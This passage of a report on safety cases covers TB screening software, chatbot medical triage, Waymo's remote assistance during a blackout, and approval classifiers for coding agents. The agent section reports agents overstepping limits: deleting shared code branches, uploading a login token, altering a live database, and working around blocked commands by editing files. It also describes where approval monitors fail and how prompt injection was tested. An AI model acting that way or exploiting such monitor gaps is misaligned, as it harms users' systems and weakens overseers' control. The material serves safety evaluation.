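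Separate thresholds found one or two more people for every 10,000 screened. The advantage was about as large at lower thresholds, but there it could have been due to chance. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to make the more complicated rule look better than it is. Separate thresholds take little extra work once the software is running, but checking that the whole programme works matters more.

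### How a programme in Manila set its threshold

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières set the score at which software would refer people to the laboratory in Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila. A mobile X-ray truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could accept about 30 of them, or 35%. Radiologists had also referred 35% of 641 earlier patients. The team found that a threshold of about 27 out of 100 would result in the same referral rate, and started at 25 to miss fewer people with TB.

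The software then referred 37.5% of people, which was more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks. About eight months later, it looked at the laboratory results by score. Only 7 of 473 samples from people scoring 28 to 31 had tested positive, and the team raised the threshold again, to 32. Its records show what other thresholds would have done:

| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 |
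|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 0 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60, the maker's recommendation | 639 | 252 | 88 |

Each increase in the threshold avoids fewer tests per person missed. Moving from 28 to 32 avoids 57, but moving from 40 to 60 avoids only 10. The maker's threshold would have missed 26% of the cases in the table, which the team considered unacceptable.

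The table leaves out anyone with tuberculosis who scored below 28, so the true number of missed cases is higher. Two other safeguards reduced the danger. Anyone with symptoms such as a long-lasting cough gave a sample whatever their score, and a radiologist could sometimes overrule the software. Staff told the researchers that missing some people was acceptable because those people would come back with symptoms. That argument is weaker here because tuberculosis is contagious and people in the district often move.

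Another programme can't simply copy the threshold of 32. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from the same 774 South Africans. With every threshold set at the midpoint of the scale, the most sensitive product found 89.1% of cases and two found fewer than half. At a threshold of 50, the product used in Manila had found 90% of cases in an earlier study elsewhere, but it found only 64% of the South African cases.

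A software update can also make an existing threshold unsuitable. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of one product in which keeping the old threshold after the update reduced specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. The new version distinguished sick people from healthy ones at least as well as the old one, but it gave higher scores, so the programme would have sent many more healthy people for tests.

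A threshold that works well on average can miss disease in the people at greatest risk. HIV can make tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray, and in one analysis the sensitivity of two products was 13.4 percentage points lower among people with HIV. At a clinic in Mozambique for people with advanced HIV, software with a threshold of 0.5 flagged only 58 of 116 patients with a recorded tuberculosis diagnosis, although the laboratory had confirmed just 24 of the 116 diagnoses. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay a laboratory test for someone with HIV who needs one. The software's operating domain can therefore be wider for finding disease than for ruling it out.

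### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A chatbot that gives medical advice has a much less clearly defined task. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions, including how soon they should see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch. Doctors wrote two cases for each of 30 scenarios, one with findings such as laboratory results and one without. Each of the 60 cases had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient reported something misleading, such as a friend's reassurance. This produced 960 responses.

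ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. These are its results for the 30 cases with a single agreed answer:

| Agreed answer | Responses that matched it | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% | 65% recommended more urgent care, but none recommended an emergency department |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 77% | |
| Go to an emergency department now | 48% | 52% recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours |

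The headline figure of 52% comes from only 64 responses to two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and 16 versions of one asthma case provide much less evidence than 16 independent cases would. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little urgency. The study found a serious weakness, but it can't show what share of real emergencies the product would miss.

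Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the difficulty lay in cases with an "element of time". In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health mentioned in its explanation an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but still recommended waiting for an appointment.

ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide, but this safeguard was unreliable too. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it contained normal ones, even though the results had no bearing on the danger.

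### Did the test measure the chatbot or the exam?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection" of how the product performs in real use. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports the company's argument that people use ChatGPT Health in continuing conversations, where they can add details and ask more questions. The study allowed one message and one answer, and told the chatbot not to ask questions.

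Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this mattered. They gave the study's 60 basic cases to six other AI models and varied the form of the question and answer. On the same four emergency cases, the share of responses rated as insufficiently urgent changed widely:

| How the researchers asked | Emergencies under-triaged |
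|---|---|
| The original prompt, with a choice of four levels | 17% |
| The original wording, without the rules for answering | 35% |
| A message in a patient's own style, with a free answer | 50% |
| The same message, with a one-letter answer | 21% |

In the patient-style test, every free-text answer rated as not urgent enough recommended care within a day or two, and many told the patient to go to an emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms got worse. Two AI judges had to reduce this advice to one of four levels of urgency. A doctor who reviewed a sample of difficult answers considered most of them safe, and often disagreed with the original study about the right level.

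This is good evidence that the 52% figure isn't a stable property of AI models. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT Health was safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that product, and the models may have given different advice in each format. They had earlier argued that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after this larger test. The format also made little difference for the asthma patient without measurements, who was referred to emergency care in at most a third of responses in every format.

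About 60% of the free answers told patients to seek more urgent care only if something else was true, such as a high blood sugar reading. Doctors often give conditional advice like this over the telephone. But when no clinician is involved, safety depends on the patient checking the condition herself, and she may not own a meter or may misjudge how ill she is.

There is also evidence against OpenAI's argument that conversation would help. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a randomised study in which 1,298 British adults acted out medical scenarios. Three chatbots named the right condition 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenarios. When participants described the scenarios in conversation, the figure fell to 34%, and the share of correct decisions about what to do fell from 56% to 44%. People who used a search engine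 or another usual source did about as well as those who used a chatbot. The chatbots were older models, and people who are ill may describe symptoms differently from people acting them out. But participants often left out important details, and a better model can help with that only if it asks for them.

### Later chatbots

Newer models seem to do better, though the tests differ too much to show a trend. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing and lung disease. Out of 50 high-risk responses each, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With so few responses, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

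*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that underestimated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23, so a rule that made them abstain when their stated confidence was low would not have prevented any of these errors.

In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (reported in Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). In July, it began offering its health features to users across the United States (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested a product that ran on a smaller, older model, so their results can't show how safe the July version is. Tests of general chatbots can't show this either, because the health product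 may have different instructions and access to medical records. Ramaswamy's team plans to test updated versions (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

### Why a narrow task is easier to defend

The figures don't show that narrow medical software is more accurate than a chatbot. The eye software missed 13% of people with the disease in its trial, and the tuberculosis software in Uganda missed about 21% at its maker's threshold, while ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated 8% of high-risk cases. These numbers come from tests too different to rank the systems by, but they suggest that the advantage of narrow software is something other than accuracy.

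Part of the advantage is that people can agree on what counts as an error. A laboratory can usually find tuberculosis bacteria in a sample, and specialists can grade a retina on a fixed scale. But doctors disagreed about whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department. A developer can't show that a chatbot stays within an error budget if reviewers don't agree on which answers are errors.

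A confirming test also lets a programme accept more false alarms. In Manila, about 85% of the people tested at a threshold of 28 had a negative result, and most of them lost little more than some time and a sample. The programme could therefore set its threshold low enough to catch many faint cases. A chatbot that sent people to an emergency department with the same rate of false alarms would overwhelm hospitals, and its users might start to ignore it.

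The test results then help staff correct the programme. Manila's team could see how many people at each score had tuberculosis, and changed the threshold twice within a year. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't learn whether a user went to hospital or what the doctors found. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot falls between the two. It covers a fixed list of drugs, but no routine test confirms each decision.

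Limiting software to a narrow task isn't enough by itself. The crisis banner had only one decision to make, and an irrelevant laboratory result could still change it.

Chatbot developers could still borrow part of this approach. Someone with type 1 diabetes who feels sick and very thirsty can use a home meter to measure ketones, a sign of ketoacidosis. The chatbot could ask for the reading and apply a fixed rule, written by doctors, for which readings and symptoms require a trip to an emergency department. If the person had no meter or didn't reply, the rule would have to treat the case as an emergency.

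## What has happened with driverless cars?

Medical software that can't judge a photograph can refer the patient to someone else, but a car in traffic has to keep driving or find a place to stop. The usual scale of driving automation, SAE J3016, is based largely on who must make sure it does. The scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. For safety cases, the most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4.

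At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car requests it. At level 4, nobody has to take over. If the trip can't continue, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself (Stanford CIS, 2022). This is the driving equivalent of a safe state. A level 3 safety case therefore needs evidence about how quickly and how well people take over, while a level 4 case needs evidence about how and where the car stops.

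The definition of a "minimal risk condition" is weaker than the name suggests. In January 2020, Britain's standards body, BSI, defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, the definition had become a stable, stopped condition that a driver or system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a busy lane could meet the second definition if driving on would be riskier.

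In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years asking for a minimum standard for this condition. He says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help in a way a human driver would not.

### What remote assistants do

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading American operator of robotaxis. When one of its cars can't determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who suggests the safest action but doesn't take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo told a US senator that its staff had never driven its cars remotely on American roads. It said some staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training (Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance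 workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

The car makes most of its decisions without remote assistants, so they don't check its outputs in ordinary driving. They also can't drive the car themselves, so they aren't a full expert fallback. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough if few cars need help at once.

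Driverless car companies largely set their own standards for remote assistance. Senator Ed Markey asked seven of them about their remote operations, and their answers showed that they tolerate different network delays (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Markey's office argues in its report that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup on board.

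### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

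Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. A Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars handled the early part of the blackout without much trouble, but that requests increasingly overloaded the assistants as the outage continued into the evening (The Voice of San Francisco). Cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing. City officials, using Waymo's data, put the number of stoppages of at least two minutes at nearly 1,600 (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed.

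Video from the city showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind stalled Waymo cars. Waymo told a state regulator that the cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). The mayor said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to clear its cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

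Emergency workers also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers called its first-responder hotline 31 times, and emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transport agency, SFCTA, reports that Waymo blamed these delays on the same surge in requests. This was a common-cause failure, because the blackout both stopped the cars and delayed the people who could have helped to move them.

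### How one cause can overwhelm a fallback

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 20 remote assistants, about the same ratio as Waymo's. Each request takes an assistant one minute, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every four hours, and different cars' requests have unrelated causes. The assistants therefore receive about 3 requests a minute and have about six times the capacity they need.

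During a blackout, each of the 800 cars meets a dark signal every four minutes and requests confirmation at one in five of them. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 40 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. After ten minutes, about 160 cars are standing still. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are blocking the road and the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute.

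| Situation | Requests per minute if nobody waits | Requests answered per minute, at most | Cars standing still | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3 | 20 | 3 | Almost none |
| Blackout | 40 | 20 | 400 | 19 minutes |
| Blackout, with 30 assistants | 40 | 30 | 200 | 6 minutes |
| Blackout, with cars requesting help a quarter as often | 10 | 20 | 10 | Almost none |
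| Blackout, with three-quarters of the cars off the road | 10 | 20 | 10 | Almost none |

The company's mistake would be to assume that requests are independent. Even years of ordinary days on which 20 assistants were more than enough would provide no evidence about a day when every car needs help for the same reason. Hiring assistants in proportion to the fleet wouldn't solve this. With 8,000 cars and 200 assistants, the same blackout would leave 4,000 cars standing still.

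The real situation can be worse than the calculated one. Smith points out that sorting and assigning requests badly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith also notes that if wireless communications had failed completely, no number of assistants could have helped.

### Waymo's remedy and Koopman's criticism

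Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service, and that they worked in smaller outages. It is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A software update gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised to improve its emergency planning and continue training first responders.

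In the example, the cars would request help less often. This should work for blackouts, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo therefore has to show in its safety case that its cars cross dark junctions safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are useful evidence, but an assistant approved some of them. Even if every crossing had been unassisted, independent and free of dangerous errors, Waymo could conclude from the rule of three only that, with 95% confidence, such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 2,300 crossings.

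Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

Koopman's criticism extends beyond Waymo's software update, since the next event to stall many cars at once may be an earthquake or a flood. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he says regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want extra permit requirements for large fleets. These requirements seem right, because 1,000 stalled cars can close a city's roads to ambulances,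 while 10 are only a nuisance.

A safety case that relies on remote assistance should state how many requests the staff can handle at once and at what point the company will start taking cars off the road. That point has to come while the cars can still reach a parking space. The case should also show that a car can move out of a traffic lane even if no one answers its request.

### How safe are Waymo's cars on average?

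Waymo's overall crash record is very good. In September 2026, the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and adds that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

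The figure for human drivers is an estimate. It depends on how well the analysts match the roads and conditions Waymo's cars drove in, and on how they account for minor crashes that people never report. Loupia calls the results promising but says the method warrants some caution.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The result may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are easy to get for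 human drivers but much harder to sort through for automated vehicles. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the study would have to have missed more than two-thirds of Waymo's crashes, or made a similarly large error in the human rate, to erase the whole difference.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's calculation required 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's total has only recently come close to that distance.

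### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety.

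Waymo had already restricted its freeway service and taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. The DMV found that the problem persisted and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

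Waymo's cars can behave this way and still have a good average because they drive so little through construction closures. Suppose closures make up one mile in every 10,000, and the cars have injury crashes there at 20 times the average human rate. Over 271 million miles, that would add about 2 crashes to the 185. The reduction would still round to 82%, even though the cars would be very dangerous to road workers.

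An average of crashes also leaves out dangerous events that happen not to injure anyone. A car that drives into a road closure while the workers are on a break adds nothing to the injury count, and neither does one that blocks a fire engine while someone waits in a burning building.

The safety case therefore needs separate limits for situations like these. Showing that the cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, by the rule of three. Cars that meet the same closure shouldn't count as independent tests, because they run the same software and may all misread the same cones.

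Barring the cars from freeways is a sensible response because it narrows the operating domain to exclude roads where the developer's claim has failed. It also inconveniences passengers fairly little, since they can take a slower route. But the restriction doesn't show that the cars can handle construction on city streets, so Waymo needs evidence about that too.

### What driverless safety cases contain

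Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the framework for its safety case. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Three supporting claims are that the vehicles drive proficiently in normal conditions, stay safe when something fails, and withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Two more are that the company keeps fixing the safety problems it finds and that it is trustworthy.

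Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's architecture, from its driving behaviour and from running the service. The blackout belongs to the third group, which is easy to neglect. Both companies' documents explain the structure of the argument without giving all the evidence, so an outsider can see what the companies intend to prove but can't judge whether they have proved it.

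*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes some of the evidence a safety case for a driverless car might contain. For requirements with a clear threshold, the developer lists each test and compares its result with the one needed to pass. Other requirements, such as keeping the car steady enough in its lane to avoid confusing other drivers, have no exact measure. For general requirements like avoiding foreseeable collisions, the developer must support a convincing argument with quantified evidence.

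### What the United Nations rules require

The UN's new global rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, says the case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must define the operating domain, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting, identify the hazards and explain how it controls them. It must support its claims with simulations, track tests and real-road tests.

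The rules distinguish between systems that need a person to take over and those that don't. A car of the first kind must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the rules require the car to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

The rules compare a driverless car with a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, 2026), but they set no numerical limit on crashes. In comments on the draft, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) said regulators need objective criteria for this comparison. It warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also asked for incident reports that state whether remote assistance was involved and how many miles the fleet drove.

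The blackout also exposes a weakness in the rules, which specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not where it should stop. Proposed guidance gives examples ranging from pulling into the nearest parking space to stopping in the lane (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). SAE, which maintains the scale of automation levels, noted in April that the text didn't require manufacturers to report a car that reaches this condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). A manufacturer could therefore count a car stopped in front of a fire station as a successful fallback.

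Governments adopted identical rules under two treaties. The 62 parties to a 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The draft rules will take effect under that agreement unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object within the six months the United Nations has allowed. An official told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News). The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether to put the rules into its own law.

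The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN text into its regulations. The US road safety agency is instead preparing voluntary guidance. The topics it proposed in July include safety cases, remote assistance and construction zones, and it plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

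## What has happened where AI agents act without approval?

A software agent can do anything its commands and passwords allow, whereas a driverless car mostly steers, accelerates and brakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents from the company's log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager because they were trying to help but went further than the user intended.

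This freedom makes a safety case harder to write. A defibrillator either shocks or doesn't, so its developer can test both decisions, but nobody can list every command an agent might run. Some commands do permanent damage, for example by deleting the only backup or publishing customers' records. An agent may also take hundreds of actions on a single task, so even if errors are rare per action, at least one becomes likely.

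### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It then completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Agents can do better than this if they notice their mistakes. An agent that repairs half of its errors in time completes 61% of 100-step tasks, and one that repairs nine in ten completes 90%. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. And if one error in ten is irreversible, about 10% of 100-step tasks will include one, however good the agent is at repairing the others.

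The share of tasks completed also depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose the agent misunderstands one task in ten, gets 10% of the steps wrong in those tasks, and makes no errors in the rest. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it now completes 90% of tasks instead of 37%. But each failed task contains about 10 errors, and many copies of the agent may misunderstand the same instruction on the same day. A developer therefore has to test whole tasks, because reliability per step doesn't determine how many will fail or how badly.

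### How a classifier replaces the user's approval

Auto mode, in which the classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In the design that Anthropic published in March, many actions never reach the classifier:

| Action | Review |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, or anything that a narrow rule set by the user allows | None |
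| Editing files inside the project folder | None, because the user can inspect the edits later through version control |
| Running shell commands, fetching web pages, using outside tools, starting other agents, or changing files outside the project | The classifier decides before the action runs |

Auto mode ignores users' rules that are broad enough to allow almost anything, such as a rule that approves every Python command.

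The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, answers yes or no. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. Without this information, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

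When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is present, the run ends.

Handing control to a user and ending the run can both be unsafe. A user who takes over may be no more attentive than the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Ending the run does little harm if the agent was editing a private copy of code, but if the agent had switched off a payment service for an update, the service stays off. For unattended agents, the safety case has to show that a run can end after any action without serious harm.

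### How much can 52 cases show?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Estimating it to within 3 percentage points would take about 600 overeager actions.

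This uncertainty matters in a large deployment. Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous. At a 17% miss rate, the classifier would miss 3 or 4 of them a day, but it could miss fewer than 2 or as many as 6. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

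In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The fast filter alone would miss fewer dangerous actions, but it would interrupt far more work. At a block rate of 8.5%, an agent taking only ordinary actions would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Reaching the limit is a nuisance if a user is present, but it ends the task if no one is there.

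### Later tests of auto mode

In August, Anthropic published an analysis of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, with an AI model grading the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The analysis covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often sessions in general cause harm.

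Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with invented dangerous actions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios repeated 10 times each. If the repeats add little new evidence, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 4% of such scenarios would succeed. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence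 about the classifier.

The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so an attacker who targets the current system may do better. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that an outside researcher published later in August, which worked in three of five runs.

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately vague requests that made the goal clear but not how much the agent could change. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions the classifier did review,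 it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These aren't error rates for ordinary use, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the test in April. But even a stronger classifier can't stop actions it doesn't review, such as edits inside the project. A safety case for auto mode therefore has to show that these edits are harmless or reversible, which may not be true if the project folder contains the settings of a live service.

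### Judging a command by what it does

A command's effects can also be hard to predict from its text, because the same "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each command in a sealed copy of the workspace first. A separate AI model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

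Researchers tested a system called Caper on 682 tasks that could lead to harm such as leaked passwords or deleted data. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file.

| How commands were approved | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the tasks with a hidden danger |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
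| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same agent, approving model and surrounding software. Neither model was Anthropic's, so the auto mode figures may not match the commercial product's.

Caper also blocked far less harmless work. Each task with a hidden danger had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model blocked commands in 61.8% of the twins without the report of effects, and in 1.0% with it.

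Restoring the workspace can't undo effects outside it, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network during their tests. An agent that has to send emails or make payments needs another safeguard for those actions. A malicious program might also detect the sealed copy and wait until later to do harm.

### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a second agent can review the request in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and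 after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions, while Anthropic's system caught 83% of real ones. The tests are too different to show which system is better. In the test by Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no restrictions and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

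According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops its current turn after the reviewer refuses 3 requests in a row or 10 of the last 50. The second limit would catch an agent that mixes forbidden requests with harmless ones. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't protect a file there that has no backup. Trębacz and colleagues add that the system offers no guarantee of security and isn't meant to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

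### Qualifying an agent for a particular job

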